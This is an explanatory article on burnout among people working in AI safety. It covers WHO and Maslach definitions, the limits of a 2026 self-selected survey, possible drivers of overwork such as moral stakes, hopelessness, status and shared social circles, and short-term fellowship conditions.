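# Burnout and Setting Limits in AI Safety Work

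## What burnout is and why AI safety work has no natural end

Burnout is a state of exhaustion, mental distance from one's job and a sense of reduced effectiveness, caused by chronic stress at work. Psychologists began using the word in the mid-1970s, at first for people in health care, social work and other caring jobs, and researchers now study burnout in every kind of occupation. AI safety work, one of the newer occupations, covers the research, testing, policy and funding that aim to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many people in the field think the stakes are very high and time is short, and they could fill almost any number of hours with useful work.

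### Definition and measurement

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists burnout in ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) explains that ICD-11 classes burnout as a reason for seeking care, but not as a medical condition. WHO attributes burnout to "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed" and gives it three dimensions: exhaustion, increased mental distance from the job (or cynicism about it), and reduced professional efficacy. By the January 2025 release, which Find-A-Code's *QD85 Burnout* (2025) reproduces, WHO had reworded the last dimension as "a sense of ineffectiveness and lack of accomplishment". The new wording makes it clearer that this dimension concerns how people see their own work, so researchers can have that sense even when their papers are as good as ever. WHO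 applies the term only to work, so exhaustion from nursing a sick parent does not count.

The three dimensions come from the Maslach Burnout Inventory (MBI), the standard questionnaire in the field. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) describes how the dimensions emerged from exploratory research, much of it interviews, with people in human service jobs. The version for general use has 16 items, according to the publisher's page (Mind Garden, *MBI*). People read statements such as "I feel emotionally drained from my work" and mark how often each applies to them, from "never" to "every day". They get separate scores for exhaustion, cynicism and professional efficacy.

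No score on the MBI marks the point where burnout begins. *How to Measure Burnout Accurately and Ethically* (Maslach and Leiter, 2021) objects to adding the three scores together, treating one bad score as burnout, and using the questionnaire to diagnose individuals. Earlier manuals printed cut-offs, but according to *Beliefs about burnout* (Bianchi and Schonfeld, 2024), these only split early samples of workers into thirds, and the MBI's creators later called them a mistake and removed them. If a survey splits its own respondents into thirds, a third of them will be classed as highly burned out, however well or badly they are doing.

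### Tiredness, depression and anxiety

Someone who is only tired may still care about the job and think they do it well. Maslach and Leiter call people "overextended" when they score badly on exhaustion alone, and reserve "burnout" for those who score badly on all three dimensions, perhaps 10% to 15% of employees. Overextended people mainly have a problem with workload, while burned-out people report trouble with several parts of working life, which can include control, fairness, recognition and conflicts of values. Shorter hours might be enough for an overextended grantmaker, but would probably do less for one who has stopped believing in the work.

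Depression is a medical diagnosis with set criteria. *Burnout or Depression?* (Baka, Prusik and Grala, 2025) lists those in the American diagnostic manual: at least five of nine symptoms, lasting at least two weeks and seriously impairing the person's life. The symptoms include low mood, loss of interest or pleasure, disturbed sleep, fatigue, guilt and thoughts of death. The first two are central, and they affect weekends, friendships and hobbies too. The main feature of an anxiety disorder is excessive fear or worry, which may have nothing to do with work. WHO's entry for burnout excludes mood disorders, anxiety disorders, adjustment disorder and disorders specifically associated with stress, which WHO classifies separately.

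Researchers disagree about whether burnout and depression are distinct conditions. Much of the evidence consists of correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly. Baka and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 14 samples (12,417 people) in which exhaustion and depression correlated at 0.80, and another of 69 studies that put the figure at 0.55. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which is roughly 64% in the first analysis and 30% in the second. In their own survey of 9,793 Polish police officers, Baka and colleagues found that burnout and depression were closely related but statistically separable.

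Burnout is hard to distinguish from depression partly because the questionnaires for the two can overlap. Maslach and Leiter pointed out that an earlier study, which found a correlation of 0.77, used a burnout measure that asked only about fatigue and a depression measure in which five of the nine questions also dealt with fatigue or its effects, so the two were almost bound to agree. But this criticism does not refute Bianchi and Schonfeld's finding that, in dozens of studies, exhaustion correlates more strongly with depressive symptoms than with cynicism or inefficacy, the other supposed components of burnout. They also argue that having a cause at work does not make burnout a separate condition, since job-related back pain is still back pain. Koutsimani and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between Burnout, Depression, and Anxiety*, treat it as an open question how far burnout can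 be distinguished from depression or anxiety.

Mistaking depression for burnout is usually riskier than the reverse. Depression is treatable and can end in suicide, and Bianchi and Schonfeld worry that people who explain their symptoms only as "burnout" will miss treatment they need. Low mood that continues outside work and lasts for weeks is a reason to see a doctor, whatever its cause.

The cause of burnout is also disputed. WHO's definition assumes that it comes from stress at work, but *Five decades of debate on burnout* (Bianchi and Sowden, 2024) reports that studies following workers over time find only a modest link. The most thorough review of these studies, by Guthier and colleagues, pooled 48 of them, with 26,319 participants. It found that job stressors such as workload had small effects on later burnout, and it found stronger evidence that burnout leads people to report more stressors.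 Personality, events outside work, poor sleep and thyroid disease may all contribute. These findings don't show that workload is harmless, but they give little reason to assume that an exhausted person's job explains everything. Nobody can say with confidence how common burnout is, because researchers define it so differently. One review found 142 definitions in 182 studies of physicians.

### Who works on AI safety

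AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI employ safety researchers alongside teams that make their systems more powerful. In her Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Parmy Olson (2026) judged from rough staffing estimates that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Governments employ others. DSIT, the British ministry for science and technology, reports that its AI Security Institute has grown to over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Nonprofits carry out research, train newcomers and press for legislation. Many others live on fellowships or short personal grants, often while looking for a permanent job.

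Philanthropists fund much of the AI safety work done outside companies and governments. According to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, donors gave the field about $9 million in 2017. In 2025 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, alone gave over $400 million and planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. The number of people who can allocate this much money carefully has not grown as fast.

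### A grantmaker's job, step by step

A grantmaker finds, investigates and recommends projects for a funder to pay for. The work often begins with a request for proposals, a public notice of what the funder would like to support. 80,000 Hours says a single request can bring in 500 projects, which someone has to read. That reading can be finished, but it starts again after the next request goes out.

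Investigating a grant has a less definite end, because one more call might always change the decision. The grantmaker asks how much the project would achieve if it went well, and whether this team could carry it out. Applicants have an incentive to overstate their record, so the grantmaker also talks to former colleagues and neutral experts. If the experts disagree, it is tempting to consult another. The grantmaker also has to settle conditions, such as whether to fund only part of the plan or to promise more money if the team reaches a milestone.

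The next step is to write a memo for whoever approves the grant. It sets out the points the decision depends on and how good the evidence is for each. The memo is done once the grant is approved or refused, and it is probably the closest thing in the job to a finished product.

After paying out a grant, the grantmaker keeps in touch with the grantee, perhaps as rarely as once a year or as often as every other week. When the grant runs out, someone must decide whether to renew it, which means judging the work again, now with an existing team's jobs at stake.

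Much of the rest of a grantmaker's job doesn't involve applications. Grantmakers go to conferences, read new research, think of organisations that ought to exist and look for people to found them. One made an international trip to persuade a researcher to leave a corporate job and help run a safety organisation. Grantmakers also advise the people they fund. 80,000 Hours describes some who recruited board members, found a performance coach for a first-time chief executive and arranged media training for a researcher whom journalists had begun to call.

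Grantmakers have an unbounded workload, meaning that useful tasks arrive, or people can find them, faster than anyone could finish them. A grantmaker can finish a memo or a batch of proposals, but looking for founders and giving advice have no natural end, and an investigation stops mainly because the grantmaker decides that it should.

Other jobs in the field also have no natural end. A research mentor can always read another draft or take on another promising student. Someone who tests AI models for dangerous abilities can always try another method, because failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. A new model may also come out before the report on the last one is ready. A policy adviser who has briefed one legislator can brief another, and has to reread a bill each time it is amended.

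### Counterfactual impact and marginal value

People in AI safety often use two ideas from economics and philosophy to decide what to do next. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person acts and what would have happened otherwise. Marginal value is the value that one more unit, such as an hour of work, adds, as opposed to the average value of all units.

Suppose a parent bakes three batches of muffins for a school fair. The first batch sells 24, the second 12 and the third none. The average is 12 muffins a batch, but the marginal value of the third batch was zero. Now suppose 20 of the 36 buyers would have bought someone else's biscuits if the parent had stayed at home. The parent's counterfactual impact was then 16 sales.

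Both ideas can push grantmakers to work more. A guide from 80,000 Hours argues that extra grantmakers matter because good projects often go unnoticed and other funders may come too late. It quotes an estimate by Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and the guide exists partly to attract recruits, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. Even if the estimate is right, it measures the value of a new hire, not the value of a tired grantmaker's eleventh hour of work in a day, which may add little.

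### The missing signal to stop

People normally stop working when they finish a task. Once the last patient has gone home or the accounts balance, whoever did the work can leave it with a clear conscience. Doctors and teachers take work home too, but a shift or a timetable gives them a rough idea of when they have done enough. An AI safety grantmaker who sends off a memo at six o'clock has no such guide, because another proposal is waiting.

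Putting off that proposal also seems risky. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks a slower answer would probably have meant losing the researchers. Anyone who has seen a case like that can imagine another among the unread proposals. Several grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they found it stressful to keep noticing gaps in the field that they could fill themselves if they changed jobs.

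Some people will cope with this worse than others. *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* (Perlinger, Ehrenthal and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 616 people that used a typology including "frenetic" burnout, found in ambitious and highly engaged workers who take on too much and do not know their limits. Work with no clear point at which they have done enough suits these people badly, but nobody would notice this from their early results, because they can be very effective at first.

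Leaving a task unfinished may do less harm than it seems. A proposal that a grantmaker sets aside for the evening may be weak, another funder may take it up, or it may lose nothing by waiting until morning. But the grantmaker often cannot tell which of these is true without opening the file, which means starting work again that evening.

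## How common burnout is and how good the evidence is

Nobody knows what share of people in AI safety are burned out. The most directly relevant figure, 59%, comes from a small 2026 survey that covered several kinds of work and asked people to tick problems on a list. Therapists and journalists have described people who became unwell, but we can't tell from their accounts how common this is.

### The 2026 survey

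Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, presented the survey on an 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. His team surveyed people working on existential risks (threats that could end or permanently cripple human civilisation), AI, animal welfare and the growth of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. The number of answers per question ranged from 60 to 110 because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out partway through. Most respondents were aged 25 to 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

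Respondents picked the difficulties they had faced from a list, choosing a median of six. The most common was trouble switching off after work, at 68%. Imposter syndrome, the private fear of not being good enough for one's job, came next at 60%, followed by burnout at 59%, guilt at 56% and anxiety or worry at 54%. Loneliness (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%) and fear of death (22%) were less common. One respondent wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough".

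52% of respondents said these difficulties hurt their effectiveness at least moderately. Although 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, very few appeared to have major depression or generalised anxiety disorder. This surprised the podcast's host, Luisa Rodriguez. Greenberg replied that the two diagnoses cover particular patterns of symptoms, and that people can struggle a good deal without fitting either.

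Another possibility is that much of the reported burnout was mild or already over. Exhaustion and depression tend to go together, so if 59% of a group were severely burned out, a fair number of them should also have been depressed.

### What a tick on a list measures

Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the 59% had "some experience with burnout", and that the word can mean anything from a loss of motivation to being too stressed to function. The figure could therefore include both a researcher who had one bad month three years ago and a grantmaker who can no longer face opening a proposal. The Maslach Burnout Inventory would distinguish them because it measures how often each feeling occurs. Maslach and Leiter's stricter test classifies at most about 15% of employees as burned out, and the gap between that and 59% may be mostly due to the difference in what people were asked.

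Lists also remind people of troubles they might not have thought to mention. For example, 22% of respondents ticked fear of death when it appeared on the list, but only about 9% brought it up when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words. The lower figure may be an undercount, since people forget things or prefer not to write them down. Still, a survey that asked only open questions would probably have found lower rates of every difficulty.

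One question was about how hard the work had been on people's mental health, with answers from zero up. A couple of respondents complained that they had no way to say the work had made them feel better. Anyone who felt better had to choose zero or skip the question, so the results probably look somewhat worse than they should.

### Who answered and who did not

People chose whether to take part, and those who were struggling may have been keener to answer questions about struggling. If 300 people in a field of 1,000 were burned out, and 15% of them filled in the survey but only 5% of the others did, the results would include 45 burned-out people and 35 others. The measured burnout rate would be 56%, almost twice the real rate of 30%.

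Self-selection can also bias the result downward, because exhausted people may ignore a survey invitation. If 5% of the burned-out people in the same field answered, and 10% of the others, the reported rate would be only 18%. Greenberg's percentages don't show whether the 59% is too high or too low, though an overestimate seems more likely when a survey is about psychological difficulty.

The respondents who dropped out add to the uncertainty. Suppose 110 people started the survey, but only 60 reached the question about burnout, and 35 of them (58%) reported it. The rate for all 110 would be 32% if none of the other 50 were burned out and 77% if all of them were. The true rate would probably be well inside that range, but people who abandon a survey about stress may differ from those who finish it.

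Even a random sample of this size would give only a rough estimate. The 95% margin of error around 59% is about 12 points either way with 60 respondents and about 9 points with 110. The ranking of the complaints is also uncertain. The one-point gap between imposter syndrome and burnout amounts to about one person. Difficulty switching off ranked first by a wider margin, but that margin was still only five to nine people.

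### How other workers compare

The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these people were worse off than anyone else. In October 2026 the recruitment firm Robert Half reported that 55% of British professionals felt burned out at work, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain's Burnout Crisis Grows* (2026). The difference between that figure and the survey's 59% is well within the margin of error. Taken at face value, the two figures suggest that people working on extinction risks are about as burned out as British professionals in general.

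These figures are not good enough to take at face value. Feeling burned out at work is not the same as having had some experience of burnout, and the British figure covers a much wider range of jobs. Still, the comparison shows why 59% is not alarming by itself, since high numbers are common in many occupations when surveys let people define burnout for themselves.

Early-career academics may be a closer match, since they too are often young and ambitious and work long hours on projects with no clear end. After Greenberg's results came out, one critic compared them with figures for doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate). A chatbot had collected the academic figures, so it is worth checking what each one measured.

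| Difficulty | Greenberg's respondents | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% of doctoral students ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% ticked it | 42% of 302 Australian doctoral students had frequent imposter thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% ticked anxiety or worry | 17% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms |
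| Depression | 29% ticked hopelessness or depression | 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% ticked loneliness or isolation | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers around Berlin were severely or very severely lonely |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdocs had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns |

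Hardly any of these rows are directly comparable. Someone can rank work–life balance among their top five concerns and still stop thinking about work every evening. The Berlin researchers answered during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people were lonely. The figures on work–life balance and on leaving come from surveys by the journal *Nature* of 6,320 doctoral students and about 7,600 postdocs. Those samples are far larger than Greenberg's, but the respondents also chose to take part, and a larger sample doesn't correct for self-selection.

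The academic figures for anxiety and depression come from a pooled analysis of studies that used symptom questionnaires, so they should be compared with Greenberg's finding on clinical disorders rather than with the items people ticked on the list. Greenberg found very few people who seemed to have a disorder, while roughly a fifth of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety or depression. On that measure, the people working on global catastrophes may have been in better mental health than the students. This conclusion is weak, because "very few" is not a percentage and having significant symptoms is a lower bar than having a disorder.

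The critic's main point was that, if the rates are similar, burnout in AI safety may simply have the same causes as in other high-pressure offices, including long hours, weak boundaries and competition for status. People in the field may prefer to believe that they suffer because their work is so important, and the critic was somewhat suspicious of this explanation because it is flattering. Believing it would also lead them to design special remedies when ordinary ones might do.

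One reply to the critic was that academia is a misleading comparison. Academics have notoriously poor mental health, low pay and a shortage of permanent posts. If people in AI safety have more money and fewer such worries but report the same distress, something else must be adding to it, and the prospect of catastrophe is an obvious candidate.

This reply holds only if the rates really are the same and AI safety jobs are more secure. The table can't establish that the rates are the same, and it is doubtful that the jobs are more secure, since many people in the field live on short fellowships and grants. The similar rates are compatible with either view, and it is still reasonable to test the critic's suggestion that ordinary working conditions explain much of the distress.

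### The estimate of lost output

The survey also prompted someone who works on AI safety to ask Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, how much productivity the field loses to mental health problems. Its estimate, given in August 2026, was 6% to 7% of total output, with an 80% confidence interval of about 3% to 13%. The person had only skimmed the model's reasoning, but thought the conclusion fairly reasonable and guessed that the real loss was larger.

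By one estimate, organisations devoted to AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. A loss of 6% to 7% would equal the work of roughly 70 full-time staff. A funder who believed the loss was that large could justify spending millions of dollars to recover even a small part of it.

A simple calculation can produce such a figure from little evidence. In Greenberg's survey, 52% of respondents said their effectiveness suffered at least moderately. If each of them lost an eighth of their output and everyone else lost nothing, the total loss would be 6.5%. If they each lost 6%, the total would be about 3%, and if they each lost 25%, it would be 13%. The survey did not measure anyone's output, so the total depends almost entirely on how much one assumes these respondents lost.

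People are also poor judges of why their work is going badly. A researcher whose experiments have failed for three months may be anxious because of the failures and then blame them on the anxiety. Cause and effect are similarly hard to separate in research on job stress and burnout.

Even an accurate estimate would not tell a funder how much output better mental health care could restore. The belief that the stakes are high leads people to change careers and work hard, but it also makes some of them anxious. Comparing the present field with an imaginary one where everyone is just as committed and nobody suffers for it will therefore overstate what a real programme could achieve. The 6% to 7% is best treated as a guess about the size of the problem, and a funder would learn more from measuring people's work before and after they got help.

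### Reports from inside the field

Rodriguez told 80,000 Hours listeners that she had also spoken to a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on existential risks. They described a common pattern in which some clients felt a kind of excitement when they first took up the work, then settled into a constant low-level state of emergency. They said burnout became more common the longer clients stayed, sometimes with periods of very hard work alternating with exhaustion.

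Therapists see only people who look for help, so they can't tell how many of their clients' colleagues are doing fine. But unlike Greenberg's team, they can watch the same person over months or years. If they are right that burnout builds up over time, a survey of people, most of whom have worked in their field for less than ten years, may understate the risk over a full career.

Journalists had reported burnout among people who work on AI's risks well before this survey. In 2022, some described exhausted members of the "responsible AI" teams that technology companies had set up to deal with problems such as biased or abusive systems. Those reports are historical background, because the teams did different work for different employers and dealt with far weaker models than today's.

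On 22 September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that several employees of Britain's AI Security Institute had taken leave or received professional counselling because of their mental health. A South Korean news report, *“우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), relays the account and attributes it to four people with knowledge of the matter. They pointed to the intense testing before each new model's release and to how quickly the technology was spreading and improving. The *Financial Times* also described growing anxiety and exhaustion among both people who develop AI and those who test it.

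Four sources make it likely that some employees took leave, but they may have been describing the same few colleagues, and their accounts can't establish a rate. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, so if "several" meant five, that would be less than 5% of them, and some people in any organisation that size will need mental health leave in an ordinary year. The headline of 이's report describes developers going on sick leave and resigning "one after another", which makes the problem sound bigger than "several" suggests. The institute does not seem to have published its own statement in response.

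The timing may have helped the story get published. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon announced on 9 September that he had left Anthropic. Editors then had more reason than usual to look for accounts of distress in the field. The report about the institute could still be accurate, but a run of such stories in one month is poor evidence that burnout itself was rising.

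Coxon's case also shows why resignations are a bad measure of burnout. He said he was leaving because AI could cause human extinction. A count of departures would include people who resign over a company's conduct without being burned out, and would omit exhausted people who stay for years because they need the salary or think nobody could replace them.

### What a better study would need

A better study would start with a sampling frame, a list of everyone it is meant to describe. For AI safety, researchers could build most of this list from organisations' staff lists, funders' grantee records and fellowship alumni lists. They could then invite people at random and report how many answered. They would also know something about the people who didn't answer, such as their job and time in the field, and could check whether any group was missing.

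The people running the study should be independent of employers and funders. Someone hoping for a grant renewal may not want to tell the funder that they can barely work, even if promised anonymity. In a field this small, an age, a job title and a city may be enough to identify a person.

Respondents should fill in a validated questionnaire, meaning one that researchers have already tested on large groups. The Maslach Burnout Inventory would do, provided the researchers did not invent a cut-off score for burnout. A short depression questionnaire would also help find people who need medical treatment. It would also be sensible to ask whether the work had improved anyone's wellbeing.

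The comparison group would have to answer the same questions in the same month. Safety researchers could be compared with other machine learning researchers, who share many of their skills and pressures. AI grantmakers could be compared with global health grantmakers, who also receive more good proposals than they can read but do not work on a threat to human survival. If the AI grantmakers scored much worse, the nature of the risk would become a more plausible explanation for their burnout.

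Sample size is a harder problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, such as 45% versus 55%, a study needs about 390 people in each group, which is ambitious but possible. Detecting a difference of four points, such as 59% versus 55%, would take about 2,400 in each group, more than twice the estimated staff of organisations devoted to AI safety. A survey of this field is therefore unlikely to settle whether its people are slightly more burned out than others.

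The study would also need to keep in touch with people who leave. Suppose 20 of 100 researchers burn out over two years and half of them quit. A survey of the 90 who remain would find ten burned-out people, or 11%, when the true figure is 20%. A follow-up of all 100 after a year or two, including those who had changed careers, would count the ten who quit and could record why they left.

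## Finding out what is driving the overwork

Suppose two grantmakers are still reading proposals at ten at night. One would feel guilty if she stopped. The other has a contract that ends in March and hopes a productive winter will earn him a new one. She might benefit from talking to a therapist about the guilt, but he mainly needs a longer contract. A week's holiday probably wouldn't help either of them for long.

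People in and around AI safety have offered six main explanations for overwork and burnout in the field. Bad working conditions have the most research behind them, although nearly all of it comes from other occupations. The research on people who feel called to their work is also good. The other explanations rest mainly on personal accounts, which can show that something happens but not how often.

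### High moral stakes

Someone who believes that their work makes human extinction slightly less likely will find it hard to justify an evening of television. Getting tired doesn't weaken the argument for working, because the stakes are just as high at night. A senior programme manager who has worked with people across the field suggested that this is why burnout can be common even among those who don't work the longest hours, since they find it hard to disengage after leaving their desks.

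Some also believe in "heroic responsibility", the idea that anyone who sees a serious problem should take charge of solving it and not count on others. This can make people more resourceful, but it is painful when they have far less power than responsibility. A policy adviser may feel responsible for an AI bill but have no vote on it.

The best evidence comes from research on callings (work that people feel they were meant to do or have a duty to do). In *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed zookeepers in the United States, then tested the resulting hypotheses in a survey of zookeepers from 157 American and Canadian zoos. Those with a sense of calling identified more strongly with their work and found more meaning in it. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to give up pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard.

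Thompson also said in BYU News' *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices* that zookeepers with a stronger sense of calling tended to earn less, perhaps because their managers knew they wouldn't quit. We can't tell from the survey whether this is the reason. People who have put up with low pay for years may also come to describe their work as a calling because it helps them make sense of the sacrifice.

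People can give up free time for a calling without burning out, and most people with callings seem to do well. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 201 studies and found that people with callings generally have higher wellbeing, especially at work. It distinguished callings centred on passion and enjoyment from those centred on duty and the needs of society. Duty-centred callings were linked more to a sense of purpose and less to pleasure. Much AI safety work is probably of this kind, so a grantmaker could find the job deeply meaningful without enjoying it much.

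Very strong callings may be different. Dobrow and colleagues cite research by Clinton, Conway and Sturges in which people with intense callings had trouble detaching from work in the evening, slept worse and had less energy the next morning. The programme manager described something similar.

People who overwork because of the moral stakes feel guilty about stopping even when the task is trivial, such as formatting a budget. They would probably be relieved if a capable colleague took over their most important problem, because they care more that it gets solved than who solves it.

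### Doubt that the work will succeed

A project can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. A 2% chance of preventing a catastrophe has enormous expected value (the value of success multiplied by its probability), but the project will still achieve nothing 49 times out of 50. One writer argues that burnout in AI safety usually comes from a lack of hope, not from overwork, and that people did not evolve to be motivated by expected value. It is especially hard to keep going if you expect to fail and think that failure could kill you.

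Doubt leads some people to work less, but others may work longer in the hope of improving the odds, or put in the same hours with less and less energy.

The evidence for this explanation is thin. The writer knew many people who had taken weeks or months off and come back with the same problem. Lost hope would explain this, but so would a bad manager who was still there when they returned.

Hopelessness can also be a symptom of depression, and the writer suggests two ways to check. The first is to think about plans that have nothing to do with AI, such as a friend's new business or a trip next summer. If those seem hopeless too, the person's view of AI safety is probably not the cause. The second is to look back over several years. Someone who was cheerful in 2023 despite giving the field poor odds should look for another explanation of why they feel bad now.

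Sometimes the doubt is justified. If a researcher thinks it over calmly and still can't see how their project would help, they should consider working on something else. A more comfortable schedule would only make it easier to carry on with a project they don't believe in.

### Neglected values

Another writer, who had recovered from severe burnout, proposed that people in effective altruism burn out because they spend years serving the values they think they should have and neglect the ones they do have. In this model, values are what drive people to act, and deciding that they ought to have a value doesn't automatically give them that drive.

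Suppose a games designer values beauty, novelty, excitement and other people's wellbeing. She is terrified to learn that a pandemic or an AI system might kill everyone. She reasons that nothing she values would survive such a catastrophe, so impact must come first. Over the next couple of years she changes her job, her friends and her hobbies, and gives up designing games because they won't save the world. Her reasoning may be sound, but she still needs beauty and novelty to keep her going, and her new life contains little of either. She ends up constantly exhausted and panics when she thinks about work.

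The writer called the model incomplete, but several readers recognised themselves in it. One had treated their wishes to watch films, go hiking and find a girlfriend as distractions to deal with after saving the world. They later accepted that they needed to live near their family and control their own schedule, and dropped the idea of moving to the Bay Area to work 80 hours a week. They reported that their motivation and productivity improved. Another reader objected that some people feel more like themselves after reorganising their lives around helping others, because that is what they wanted most.

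This explanation is hard to test because people have limited insight into their own values, and we can always say after someone burns out that they can't have truly valued the work. Its prediction about what will help is more useful. If the games designer spends a Saturday on a new game and finds her job easier on Monday, neglected values are a good candidate for the cause. If she spends the Saturday feeling guilty, the moral stakes may be the bigger problem. If she no longer enjoys designing games at all, she should consider whether she is depressed.

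### Status and the wish to be special

Status can drive overwork. Telling people that you work on saving the world impresses them, and ambitious professionals respect important, demanding work much more than a moderate job that leaves time for hobbies. Some people in AI safety also admire colleagues who work extremely hard, and managers may tell valued staff that the organisation couldn't cope without them. Someone who hears this often enough may feel that cutting their hours would make them ordinary.

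A programmer who left a well-paid job after his paternity leave recalled that his colleagues were surprised, even though they knew he could afford to leave. He thought many effective altruists make work the centre of their lives because the people around them do. He predicted that those from cultures without this pressure would hardly burn out at all, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Many of the zookeepers made large sacrifices despite low pay and few chances of promotion, which suggests that status isn't the only cause of overwork. But people can also compete for the respect of a small group, and a researcher unknown to the public may care a great deal about what 50 colleagues think.

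Few people will say in a survey that they overwork to feel special, and many won't admit it to themselves. Their reaction to someone else's success may be more revealing. Suppose a researcher has spent a year on a method for detecting deception in AI models, and another team publishes a better one. A researcher who cares only about the risk should be pleased, at least once the initial disappointment passes. If the disappointment lasts for weeks, status probably matters to them too. Another clue is how someone spends the extra hours, since a person who wants admiration will find it easier to stay late preparing a public talk than helping with a colleague's budget.

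### Living and working with the same people

In the San Francisco Bay Area, someone can work with AI safety people, live with them, and see them at parties on the weekend. A university organiser described this after a summer 2026 residency at Constellation, an office where people from many of the main AI safety organisations work. Conversations at lunch and at home were often about AI safety.

The organiser described one resident who arrived well connected and planning a major life change for the field, but soon burned out and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload didn't seem to be the only cause. The resident already had trouble separating work from private life, and in the Bay Area there were few boundaries between the two.

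Living like this also changes what seems normal. One of the organiser's colleagues had picked up so many gestures and speech habits from people in the field that someone else could tell who had influenced him. People presumably pick up working hours in the same way. If everyone in a house answers messages at midnight, a housemate who stops at seven may feel lazy, even though most people would consider seven late. Leaving the job can also be harder when it might mean losing a home and most of one's friends.

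The organiser was mostly glad of the experience and thought being close to people who understand the work makes it less lonely. Moving away can be isolating. One person who had gone back to Philadelphia said thinking about AI safety outside the main hubs was maddening because so few people there understood or supported it.

One way to test this explanation is to keep the same job and hours for a few weeks but spend the evenings with people who don't work on AI. If it becomes easier to switch off, the social setting was part of the problem. A holiday is a worse test because it changes the people around someone and stops the work at the same time.

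### Ordinary bad conditions

The critic who compared people in AI safety with early-career academics suspected that much of their distress had ordinary causes. The job demands-resources model is the most widely used account of those causes. Job demands, such as time pressure or too much work, require sustained effort and therefore cause strain. Job resources reduce that strain or help people reach their goals or develop. They include useful feedback, support from colleagues and control over one's own work.

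*An Instrument to Operationalize the Balance between Risks and Resources* describes the "strain process" through which demands lead to burnout in this model. When demands rise, people who want to maintain their performance put in extra effort. They may succeed, but the effort makes them tired and irritable, and if they have to keep it up they become exhausted. Because their output can look normal in the meantime, a manager who watches only output may notice too late. Resources work through a separate, motivational process that makes people more engaged in their jobs.

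Two people can have the same amount of work when only one of them has the resources to deal with it. Suppose two grantmakers each have 40 proposals to assess in a month. One knows the funding bar, can approve small grants alone and has a manager who answers questions the same day. The other has to guess at the bar, waits a week for each answer and then finds that a director wanted something else.

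The kind of demand also matters. *Psychometric Assessment of the Physicians' Job Demands and Resources Scale* separates challenging demands, such as responsibility and time pressure, from hindrances, such as conflicting roles. A funder that tells a grantmaker both to move quickly and to investigate everything thoroughly has created a hindrance that working harder won't remove.

The model has a lot of support. *Psychosocial Burden and Strains of Pedagogues* cites Alarcon's analysis of 231 studies, which confirmed the model's main assumptions in various occupations. But the review by Guthier and colleagues found that job stressors had only small effects on later burnout, so the model is probably better at showing which conditions are risky than at predicting who will burn out.

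Resources don't always soften the effect of demands as the model predicts. Popucza (2026), in *Emotional demands and burnout*, surveyed 1,506 people in health care, care and human service jobs. Those with more resources were generally less exhausted. But among people who found their work more meaningful, emotionally demanding contact with others was more closely linked to exhaustion. The survey was done at one point in time, so it can't show what caused what, but it gives managers a reason not to assume that an inspiring mission will protect their staff.

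*Physical, psychological and occupational consequences of job burnout* summarises research finding that managers affect burnout mostly indirectly, by lowering demands and providing resources. Experienced managers are scarce in AI safety. Several people at the 2026 residency were surprised that senior colleagues did not always make their expectations clear or follow through on routine tasks. Some of these colleagues were excellent in a crisis, and a field that treats everything as urgent may reward that skill while neglecting the duller habits of good management.

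#### Short contracts and repeated applications

Many people enter AI safety through fellowships, short paid programmes in which they do research under a mentor. MATS (2026), which runs one of the best known, offered a ten-week fellowship this autumn, from 28 September to 4 December. Fellows received $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. The terms are generous, but fellows without a job to go back to have to start looking for their next position almost as soon as they arrive.

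An earlier group shows how many applications this can take. After a ten-week programme in early 2024, MATS fellows could apply for a four-month extension. They needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and, usually, a grant from an outside funder. Of the 50 who applied, 36 got in. Fellows who stayed to the end had typically gone through three rounds of selection, for the programme, the extension and the grant, to get a little over six months of work, and they then had to find a job.

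When MATS followed up about five months later, 18 people replied. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three had not found work. In an earlier survey, most of those considering independent research said they worried about its stability. Three people are too few to give a reliable unemployment rate, but MATS called these cases a partial failure of its preparation for life after the programme.

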